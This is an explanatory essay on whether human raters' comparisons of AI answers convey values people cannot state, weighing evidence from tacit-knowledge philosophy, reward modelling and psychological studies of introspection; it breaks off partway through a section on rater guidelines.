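# Recognizing versus stating: can human comparisons of AI answers convey values people cannot put into words?

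## What it means to recognize a value one cannot state

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which first learn to predict text people have written. Developers then use two forms of human judgment to adjust how a model behaves. People write down how the model should act, in rules, principles or longer documents, and they also compare the model's answers and pick the better one. On one view, the comparisons convey something no document can, because a person may recognize an answer that honours a value without being able to say what the value is. On the opposing view, raters (the paid workers or voting users who compare answers) mostly notice breaches of norms that somebody has already written down, so their choices add little to the documents.

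In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that her dog has died of an infection that a vet could have treated a week earlier. She adds that he had also gone off his food in the spring and recovered, and asks whether she could have done something differently. Reply A reads: "Maybe, if a vet had seen him in the first day or two. But what you had in front of you was a dog who was off his food, and last time he was fine by the weekend. What was he called?" Reply B reads: "Earlier treatment might have changed the outcome. Hindsight offers a clarity that nobody has at the time, and the depth of your grief is a measure of how much you cared for him."

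Both replies are honest and kind, and neither pretends that nothing could have saved the dog. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, discusses almost the same situation. It advises against false reassurance and suggests pointing out that hindsight creates a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that grief reflects how much the owner cared. Reply B follows this advice almost exactly, and reply A is consistent with it.

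Suppose that most people prefer A, though nobody has shown this pair to raters. Asked why, they say that A is warmer. But a writer told to "be warmer" could easily make B worse by adding a line about how sorry the chatbot is. "Use the details she gave" comes closer, but plenty of form letters do that too. The raters can recognize the better reply, but their explanations would not enable anyone else to write one. A tacit value is, roughly, something a person cares about and responds to in particular cases but cannot state well enough for someone else to apply. A stated norm, by contrast, is a standard that somebody has already put into words, whether in guidelines for raters, a constitution, a law or common moral talk.

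### Why some values go unwritten

A model can learn from text only what people have put there, and people leave out a great deal. Computational linguists use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) credits the term to Gordon and Van Durme (2013) and gives the example of breathing, which people do constantly but seldom write about because it is so obvious.

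What people leave unsaid affects the models trained on their writing. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people write "people murder" more often than "people breathe", and that models trained on such text have wrongly inferred that murder is more common. Their own study concerns image captions. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they argue that speakers try to be brief and relevant and to say no more than needed, so someone describing a photograph writes "a cat and a dog" without saying which animal is on the left. They estimate that about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, actually describe a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Models trained on captions did badly at spatial reasoning, counting, negation and the order of events, and more data, larger models and captions translated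 from other languages did not fix this. Changing the instructions given to caption writers did help. For the same photographs, some sets of instructions produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as others.

None of this is about values, so applying it to them is an inference, though a plausible one. Some of what people care about goes unwritten because it is obvious. Hardly anyone writes down, for example, that one should not sound cheerful on hearing of a death. Some of it people know by feel, such as how long to hold an embrace or when a silence has lasted long enough. Some of it is hard to phrase, like the difference between the two replies about the dog. By contrast, people write at length about values that have familiar names, such as honesty, fairness and privacy. Articulability bias is the resulting tendency of text to over-represent values that are easy to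 put into words and omit those that are not.

It is unclear how strong the tendency is, because text contains more than statements of principle. Novels and letters show people comforting one another well and badly, and a model may learn much from them that no author stated as a rule. Research on images offers a parallel. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", yet models handle the colours of objects well. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a colour word works in much the same way from one object to the next, so a model can combine colours and objects it has rarely seen described together. Words like "before" and "after" are harder to combine because what they look like depends on the event. It is an open question whether consolation works in much the same way across situations, like "yellow", or varies with each one, like "before", and much of the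 dispute over comparisons depends on the answer.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The modern idea that people act on knowledge they cannot put into words goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, best known for saying that we can know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of how she does it is entirely wrong. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as the ride or a face, by relying on many particulars to which we are not attending, and so we often cannot say what those particulars are. Turning our attention to them tends to spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

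Recognition works the same way on this account. People read moods in faces every day but can name the signs only vaguely. Polanyi describes how the British police had witnesses build a likeness by picking the closest eyes, lips and chin from a file of 550 facial features. Even so, the composite could serve only as one clue among others. He also tells how the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only after seeing film of him walking about. Even a long list of features can leave out some of what a person recognizes from seeing the whole, and a checklist meant to replace raters has the same problem.

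Polanyi thought, however, that tacit knowledge could be uncovered in part. In experiments he cites, subjects saw nonsense syllables, some of which preceded an electric shock. They came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Once someone had identified the syllables for them, they could readily observe the pattern. Studies of movement likewise reveal some of the muscular acts in a skill, but Polanyi held that such studies are always incomplete, since the learner still has to find the knack of combining those acts. Teaching by example leaves a similar gap, because the pupil has to work out what the teacher's examples have in common.

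The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi had conflated several kinds of tacit knowledge. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* separates three. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The knower may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle, and science could in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in it. Collins argues that this last kind cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that no series of small steps from present knowledge would make it explicit, though some genius might yet find a way.

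Collins distinguishes bodily skill from knowing what a community will accept. Machines can take over much of what a master baker does, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what people who eat bread will accept. Similarly, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but everyone who knows the art would see that this was no way to win. Recognizing this has little to do with bodily skill. Collins adds that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, which makes them hard to sort by asking raters.

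"People cannot state this value" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about comparisons.

People who seem unable to state a value may simply not have done so, because nobody asked or the point seemed too obvious. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out a goal. For example, a programmer probably does not want the model to switch to another programming language. Anyone can state that preference once it occurs to them. The caption studies are another example, since better instructions brought out much of what was missing. Values that people have merely not stated are not tacit in the sense defined above, and one can learn them by asking people and writing down their replies.

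It may mean that people cannot state the value unaided. The subjects in the shock experiments were in this position, and Collins's somatic knowledge is close to it. An observer who studied enough of people's choices could write down the pattern, and the people might then agree that they had been responding to it. Comparisons would then be valuable as evidence, but good enough written criteria could eventually replace them.

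A third possible meaning is that nobody can state the value, however clever or patient they are. Only in this case could comparisons convey something that writing never could, and they may still fail to. On Collins's view, people acquire collective knowledge through social life, and a file of choices captures only a small part of social life. The strongest claims for human comparisons depend on this third meaning, but much of the everyday evidence for them (people struggle to explain their tastes) supports only the two weaker meanings.

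An influence on a rater's choice is not a value just because the rater cannot state it. Polanyi's cyclist knows something she cannot tell, without necessarily caring about it. Similarly, a rater's choice can depend on something unspoken that they would reject if they noticed it.

### Two routes from human judgment to a model

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 95 papers, describes how developers usually train a model on human comparisons. They start with a model already trained on text and have it produce several answers to the same request. Raters compare the answers, usually two at a time, though some projects have asked them to rank as many as nine. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer and to give each answer a score. Finally, they train the original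 model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model shifts towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters provide comparative feedback, which means they indicate which answer is better without having to explain why.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

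P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. The sigmoid function turns that difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88. If nine raters in ten preferred the plainer reply about the dog, its score would have to be about 2.2 points higher than the other's. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have meaning only relative to one another, as chess ratings do. During training, the developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

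This formula does not include the rater's reason. That appeals to people who believe in tacit values, because the reward model can be a large neural network that learns any regularity in the choices, including one without a name. It is also a weakness, because if raters favor longer or confident answers, the network will learn that just as readily.

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted a way to handle tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior". The full sentence contrasts recognizing a behaviour with demonstrating it and doesn't mention describing it in words, though the quoted phrase alone sounds like an argument for tacit values. A person cannot show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move, but can see whether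 it moves well. The researchers were also concerned that nobody knew how to write a suitable reward function, meaning a formula over the robot's sensor readings, for a task like scrambling an egg.

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments with simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which was better, typically in three to five seconds. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way with about an hour of human feedback. But the contractors had first read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, so the goal was already in words, and the comparisons were used to turn that description into a precise reward. The experiments showed that comparisons can convey a goal nobody can write as a formula, but not whether they can convey one nobody can put into words.

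In the other route, people write criteria and an AI judge applies them to answers. Kirk and colleagues cite an early version in which people supplied a list of principles, called a constitution, and AI feedback applied it during training. Criteria can also be much narrower. To test how well models follow its published rules, OpenAI gives a grader model a short rubric for each request. One rubric counts a reply as compliant only if it consists of a single haiku and nothing else. These rubrics are used for evaluation rather than training, but the judge applies written criteria to an answer in the same way.

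The laboratories' own documents from 2026 give written criteria a large part in training. In *Claude's new constitution*, the January post that introduced the document, Anthropic reports using the constitution at various stages of training and describes its role as "even more central" than that of earlier versions. Claude itself uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings look just like a human rater's, but they come from a model's reading of a document. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents its rulebook for model behaviour as a target to train toward and evaluate against. Neither post gives a figure for how much weight human comparisons still carry. Outside the companies, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, judge that developers now improve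 models "primarily" through constitutions, rubrics and automatic checks. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, likewise see researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges. They found that most of those papers never define values and use preferences as a substitute.

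The companies do not claim that their documents capture everything. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules may never cover all that matters in a model's behaviour, and that tone and style can be hard to convey in prose, which is one reason its rulebook includes sample answers. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this does the person no good, might learn to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. So the documents rely partly on examples as well as stated principles. When an AI judge reads a word like "compassionately", it has to fill in the meaning from everything else it has learned, most of which is text. Articulability bias could return at that point, however well the principle is drafted.

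### Two accounts of a rater's choice

If written criteria increasingly replace human raters, it matters what the raters were contributing. Their choices alone do not show this, because different causes can lead to the same choice. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues imagine a rater comparing two replies to a request for advice about stress, one offering practical strategies and the other sympathy. The rater is under acute stress and picks the sympathetic reply. The training process records only that choice, and may treat it as a preference for sympathy over practical advice in every situation. Asking raters for their reasons would add information, but people's accounts of their own choices are fallible, as Polanyi's shock experiments suggest.

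According to the recognition account, raters choose as they do because of values they cannot state, so their comparisons can convey values that written statements leave out. On this account, raters in the case of the dog prefer the plainer reply because it shows something they care about but could not specify for anyone else, perhaps a kind of attention to this woman and this animal. A reward model trained on many such choices could learn to favour that quality without anyone naming it.

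According to the norm-breach account, choices mainly reflect violations of stated norms, so comparisons inherit the bias of text. Raters reject the reply about hindsight and the depth of grief because it sounds canned. Guides to writing condolence letters warn against this, so the rule has been stated even if the raters cannot cite it. When neither answer breaks a stated norm, choices should, on this account, scatter or follow surface cues such as length, formatting or a confident tone, which sway raters without reflecting any value they would endorse. Written instructions to raters may strengthen the influence of stated norms because, as Kirk and colleagues observe, whoever writes the guidelines can influence the feedback.

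Each account could be right about some choices, so the disagreement is over what share of choices each explains, and for which kinds of answer. A defender of the norm-breach account can accept that people have tacit values and act on them at a bedside or a funeral. The two sides disagree about whether those values still influence a rater who is choosing between two answers on a screen.

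## The case that people recognize more than they can say

The argument behind the recognition account fits in a few lines.

1. People respond reliably to some values when they meet them in particular cases.
2. They cannot state the standard behind those responses well enough for someone else to apply it.
3. A comparison asks only for the response.
4. A model fitted to enough responses can learn the standard behind them.

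Therefore a model fitted to comparisons can learn values that no text contains.

The premise that a comparison requires only the response is true by design. The other three are empirical, and any of them could hold for one value and fail for another. The premise about learning is probably the least troublesome, though it is unclear how well a reward model would find a subtle pattern in noisy choices.

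The conclusion goes further than the premises, since novels and letters may contain values that raters cannot state. A weaker conclusion would be that comparisons convey what written criteria leave out, which is enough for debating whether constitutions and rubrics can replace raters.

Most of the psychological evidence concerns whether people respond consistently to something and whether they can say what it is. It is hard to establish both in one experiment, because when people explain themselves badly, the experimenter's question may be at fault.

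### Reasons given after the fact

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passersby in a store judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

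Their other experiments produced similar mistakes. In one, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Those who saw him behave coldly mostly found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, while those who saw him behave warmly mostly found them attractive. The students who saw the cold version insisted that his accent and looks had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike his accent and looks.

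Nisbett and Wilson also gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had based their answers on a shared theory of what moves readers. People will even explain a choice they did not make, as in the "choice blindness" experiments that *People confabulate with high confidence* describes.

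If explanations come from a common set of plausible reasons, this supports the recognition account. A company that asks its raters why they preferred an answer, then writes guidelines from their replies, will mostly collect reasons that people already commonly give. The raters' choices could still reflect something their explanations leave out. But that may not be worth having, since in the stocking study, shoppers' explanations left out the stocking's place in the row, which shoppers do not care about.

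Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, also dispute what the stocking study shows. Shoppers may have worked from left to right, preferring each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With identical stockings, this rule would lead them to the right-most pair. If so, shoppers who said they had chosen on quality were describing their rule correctly. By the same reasoning, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one is not unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. On this account, the interviewers should have asked about comparing the pairs in sequence instead of about position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the same study, makes the related objection that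 sceptics about introspection confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself.

Newer evidence suggests that people have partial insight into what influences their judgments. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that together induce 11 classic biases, then asked them whether and how each bias had influenced them. Their reports correlated with the measured influence at 0.3 to 0.45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate. Nisbett and Wilson, who found their own subjects "virtually never accurate", seem to have overstated the problem. But these correlations leave most of the variation in people's susceptibility unexplained, so a developer could not rely on raters' explanations alone.

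### Picking one's own policy out of an array

To find out whether people can state a standard, a researcher needs some independent record of what the standard is. Psychologists obtain one by a method called policy capturing. A doctor, for instance, judges a long series of patients, each with the same list of facts, or cues. The researchers then fit a formula such as

judgment = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ,

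where each x is the value of one cue for that patient and each b is the weight that best reproduces the doctor's judgments. They also ask the doctor to state the weights, perhaps by dividing 100 points among the cues, and compare the two sets. The fitted formula is a simple relative of a reward model, since it too learns from judgments without asking for reasons.

Early comparisons suggested that people knew little about how they made their own judgments. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study by Slovic and colleagues in which the weights 13 stockbrokers said they gave to different cues correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgments. People tended to overestimate how much they relied on minor cues and underestimate how much they relied on major ones.

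Reilly and Doherty tested whether people could recognize their own judgment policies, in a 1989 paper and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They showed subjects an array of policies, each in the form of a set of weights, and asked them to find their own. The subjects had only poor to moderate insight on the usual measures, but they recognized their policies so well that Reilly and Doherty described an "astonishing degree of insight" in the 1989 paper. Reilly and Doherty also compared the weights that subjects stated with weights fitted to their judgments, using each set to predict judgments left out of the fitting. The fitted weights predicted better in almost every case. Newell and Shanks grant that the fitted policies appear to capture "something else", which the subjects could not communicate.

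This finding fits the recognition argument more closely than any other in this literature. People could not accurately state their standard unaided, just as Polanyi's subjects could not state the pattern of the electric shocks. But they followed it consistently enough for a simple formula to learn it from their judgments, and they recognized it on sight in a written description, once a researcher had put it into numbers. If raters are like this, written criteria could eventually replace their comparisons.

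How much such subjects recognize is also uncertain. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries and colleagues (2000) gave the task to 32 British family physicians. Ten months earlier, as Newell and Shanks recount, the doctors had made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues such as age and cholesterol level. Each doctor then saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including the doctor's own, and chose the three that looked most familiar. They did the same with charts of the weights that doctors had stated. Their three choices included their own chart 48% of the time for fitted weights and 50% for stated weights, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

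Some of Reilly and Doherty's subjects had mentioned remembering particular numbers they had assigned. Such memories are unlikely to explain the results of Harries and colleagues, whose doctors were tested after ten months and saw bar charts instead of numbers. The doctors identified their own policies well above chance, but they did no better with policies they had stated than with policies inferred from their decisions. This could support the recognition account, because they recognized a policy they had never put into words as readily as one they had. But Harries and colleagues suggest that doctors may know what they attend to and not how much it counts. In a second study, with 30 doctors, the information the doctors looked up resembled their ratings of what influenced them, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. A doctor who remembers always checking cholesterol might do fairly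 well with the bar charts without recognizing a standard.

The gap between stated and fitted weights may be partly an artefact. A subject usually states the weights once, after many judgments, whereas the formula is fitted to all of them. Harries and colleagues also describe a doctor who uses being overweight and having high blood pressure interchangeably, because the two tend to occur together in real patients. Experimenters often separate such cues to measure the influence of each. The doctor may then switch between them from patient to patient and truthfully call both very important, while the formula gives each only a moderate weight.

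Better questions narrow the gap between how people say they judge and how they actually judge. After every prediction, Lagnado and colleagues (2006) asked people how much they had relied on each cue, and these reports correlated strongly with the fitted weights. Ikomi and Guion (2000) used structured interviews to draw out the policies of 19 flight instructors. For 12 of them, the stated policy predicted the instructor's judgments better than the fitted weights did.

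Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, questions treating the formula fitted to a person's judgments as the truth and the person's own account as mistaken. Both are attempts to recover the process behind the judgments, and either can fail. Rakow applied the usual analysis to the predictions of a statistical rule that used seven cues to estimate an applicant's chance of a university place. The analysis detected only five of them. By the standard reasoning, an accurate report that the rule used all seven would have counted as poor self-insight.

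Two other commentators on Newell and Shanks's article agreed that many studies had measured awareness badly, and suggested this was because researchers who hope to find an unconscious influence have an incentive to use a weak test of awareness. But they doubted that better questions would remove the mismatch. Several theories of the mind hold that the processes that report on thinking have access to only part of it. If so, even a careful interview will miss some influences. In their reply, Newell and Shanks rejected the starting assumption that all decisions are unconscious and denied that the burden of proof falls on those who think otherwise.

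The recognition argument depends on how much of people's judgment remains unstated after a good interview. The corresponding quantity in AI training is the articulation gap, meaning how much better a model trained directly on people's choices predicts those choices than the best written criteria do. A large gap against a hastily written rubric would be as weak as evidence as a stockbroker's hurried division of 100 points.

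### What grammar learners knew

Policy-capturing experiments give people a list of cues, but in the experiments that the psychologist Arthur Reber began publishing in 1967, subjects had to work out for themselves what to look for. They studied strings of letters, such as MTTVRX and VXVT, that followed a hidden set of rules, which Reber called an artificial grammar. The subjects then sorted new strings by whether the strings obeyed the grammar. Most did better than chance, yet they seemed unable to describe the rules. Later versions of the task asked people only which strings they preferred, and people sorted the strings in much the same way.

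Reber took the results to mean that people can unconsciously abstract the structure of what they encounter. If he was right, people might acquire tacit values in the same way. For example, someone who had seen enough tactful and tactless behaviour could reliably tell the two apart without ever having learned a rule.

In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) suspected that subjects were only remembering which letters they had seen side by side. They tested this in three experiments with 264 psychology students. In the first, some students spent ten minutes studying whole strings, while others studied only the separate pairs of letters that made them up, and so could not learn the grammar's larger structure. Perruchet and Pacteau set aside test strings with an illegal first letter, because students who had seen only pairs could not have detected the error. On the remaining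 strings, students who had studied whole strings were right 59.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for those who had studied pairs.

Each ungrammatical string in the second experiment either contained a pair of letters that the grammar never allows or contained only permitted pairs, with one in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau calculated the students' scores as the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so guessing would give zero. The students averaged about 20 on strings with a forbidden pair, but only 7 on strings with a misplaced pair.

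In the third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs of letters. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to simulate what would happen if each student rejected any string with an unfamiliar pair. The simulation scored 18.9 on the test from the first experiment, where real students had scored 17.2. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how they classified whole strings.

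Reber defended the original interpretation, and Perruchet and Pacteau replied in *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar* that the case for unconscious rules was still not compelling. Knowledge of permitted pairs doesn't fully explain their own data, because students did slightly better than chance even with misplaced pairs, where a list of permitted pairs is no help. But most of what had looked like a grasp of grammar that people couldn't put into words was knowledge of fragments, which the students could recognize when asked. Earlier subjects had probably never learned the rules, which is partly why they failed to report them.

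Something similar could be true of the two replies to the woman whose dog died. A rater who calls the plainer reply warmer may be reacting to particular words in the other, such as a stock phrase about hindsight or an abstract noun in place of a detail the woman had given. An investigator could list these, although the word "warmer" would not have led anyone to them. The rater would then have real difficulty explaining the choice, but a checklist based on enough research might still reproduce the choice.

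### Moral verdicts without reasons

In a 2000 manuscript, *Moral Dumbfounding*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, looked for the same pattern in moral judgment, which is very different from judging letter strings. They interviewed students about acts that seem offensive but, as described, harm nobody. In the most famous story, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students condemned them, citing dangers such as birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many students abandoned their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said that they knew it was wrong but could not explain why.

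Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the case in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) and found that many people do not believe the story's assurances. Someone who still thinks the siblings risked serious harm has a reason for condemning them, even if an interviewer repeatedly rejects it. Once the researchers accounted for these doubts, and for people who thought the act broke a norm that mattered in its own right, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that people who endorse a principle when a researcher offers it often do not mention it unprompted or apply it consistently. Endorsing a principle afterwards is therefore weak evidence that it produced the verdict.

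This dispute is about whether people have grounds for their verdict, whereas the recognition argument depends on a standard that people cannot state. The students could state their standard, which was that siblings should not have sex with each other. Laws and religious texts have included this rule for centuries, and it will have appeared many times in a model's training text. Moral dumbfounding, if it exists, shows that people can hold a norm without being able to justify it. The norm-breach account also predicts a quick and confident reaction when someone breaks a familiar rule.

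### Ranking essays without a mark scheme

Teachers who use comparative judgment do something much closer to rating AI answers. They read two essays at a time and choose the better one, instead of marking each against a rubric. A statistical model, often the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, turns many of these choices into a score for each essay. The method comes from work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to build a scale from comparisons.

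The resulting rankings can be quite consistent. San Verhavert and colleagues' *A Meta-analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (2019) combined results from 49 assessments and estimated that it takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between pieces of work, as the assessors see them, rather than noise. Each comparison involves two essays, so 100 essays would require 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90.

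Some published reliabilities are probably too high. Software often chooses each new pair based on earlier results, and Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello showed in a 2019 paper on adaptive comparative judgment that this can inflate the estimate. But with enough comparisons and no adaptive selection, assessors still seem able to agree on the relative quality of complicated pieces of writing without anyone telling them which features to count.

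Assessors who agree without a rubric might still have been able to write down the features they were judging. Many have spent years marking to rubrics and may still be applying them from memory. Their agreement also does not show which features they are responding to. If every assessor were biased toward long essays, their rankings would be very reliable. Comparative judgment therefore supports the claim that people respond consistently in particular cases, but it does not show whether they are responding to a value or whether they could state it.

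### When people know how they chose

The recent studies most damaging to the argument test whether people can state what drives their preferences. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) introduced the Awareness of Choice Processes task. In each of two studies, they asked 300 Americans to make 100 choices between hypothetical rental homes that varied on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards the participants reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute. A third study used real films, which varied in attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

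Earlier research had generally assumed that everybody weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris, Carlson and colleagues fitted several methods to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people chose that way. Without that assumption, people's reports looked much more accurate. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants had more trouble identifying their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with one in six by chance.

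People might report their weights accurately without introspection, by inferring them from their past choices. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The participants were still more accurate than the observers, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Most specialists expected participants to be less accurate than they were. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the correlation, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

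If raters had equally good insight into their preferences among AI answers, a developer could ask them what they cared about and how much, write it down, and have an AI judge apply it. Comparisons would still be useful for checking the list and adjusting the weights, since even a correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. But people would be able to state the values concerned, so the argument that only comparisons can convey those values would fail.

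Evidence of poor self-insight makes it more credible that raters cannot state their standard, but it also gives more reason to wonder whether they are responding to a value at all. People who know what influenced their choice are less likely to have responded to something they would reject as a reason, such as a stocking's place in a row.

The home and film studies cannot settle whether raters have this kind of insight, because the experimenters had already named the attributes. Kitchen quality, for example, appeared in a table, and participants reported only how much it counted. For someone comparing the two replies about the dog, the hard part is identifying the attribute more precisely than "warmer". Morris, Carlson and colleagues think it plausible that attributes are harder to notice when nobody lays them out so explicitly. The lower correlation for films, whose qualities are vaguer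 than the size of a home, may be a sign of this, although the studies also differed in other ways.

### From homes and essays to AI answers

None of these experiments asked people to compare AI answers, and very few of the choices concerned how one person should treat another. Recognition may not work as well for those judgments. Doctors and teachers have experience of many real cases, and someone choosing a home can imagine living in it. But a rater comparing two replies to a grieving stranger may have little experience of bereavement and no way of knowing how the stranger would take either reply.

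Moral and social choices could also be harder to explain for reasons that don't support the recognition account. Morris, Carlson and colleagues point out that people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their social biases, or may know about them and prefer not to say. In either case, the criteria people write down would predict their choices less well. A researcher who saw only this gap between criteria and choices might mistake an unadmitted prejudice for a value too subtle to put into words.

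The claim that people recognize more than they can say therefore needs evidence from pairs of answers that differ in a quality such as patience, tact or respect, where neither answer breaks a stated norm. Raters would have to agree about which answer is better, even when both have the same length and polish. Other people would have to be unable to predict the raters' choices from their explanations, even after a good interviewer had drawn those explanations out. The raters would also have to stand by their choices on reflection.

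## The case that raters mainly notice breaches of stated norms

People can choose by familiar rules even when they can't explain their choices. A defender of the norm-breach account can therefore accept most of the evidence on poor self-knowledge but dispute what it implies about raters. On this view, the important questions are which features of an answer a rater notices in the short time a comparison takes, and which of those features affect the choice.

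The account claims both that raters respond more to faults than to merits and that somebody has already put the faults they respond to into words. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other, since a fault may break a rule that nobody has put into words.

Four mechanisms make this account plausible. Guidelines direct raters to stated standards. A fault in an answer is easier to notice than a missing merit. Bad features tend to count for more than good ones. And people prefer choices they can justify, which favours considerations that already have names.

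### Guidelines tell raters what to look for

Detailed instructions can make people judge alike. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal views and 0.15 with the short definition.

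So a sufficiently detailed document can largely displace a rater's own view, and the rater's choices will then repeat much of what the company wrote. This is the most direct evidence that human judgments can repeat stated norms. But the short definition had no such effect, and projects differ in how much they tell raters. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, some teams wrote guidelines meant to minimize ambiguity, while others let raters interpret the key concepts "as they see fit". Several teams with strict guidelines still found low agreement. Ordinary users who vote on answers usually have no guidelines.

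People also pick up patterns from guidelines that nobody meant as rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 collections of test questions for language models, written by paid workers who had first read instructions with examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples for a collection shared one pattern of wording, and 60.5% of the workers' questions repeated it. In a set of questions about how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration. The pattern became much rarer in the two collections where the researchers tried leaving out the examples. A rater who picks A or B has no wording to copy, but guidelines for raters often include worked examples, and raters may learn from them which differences to notice.

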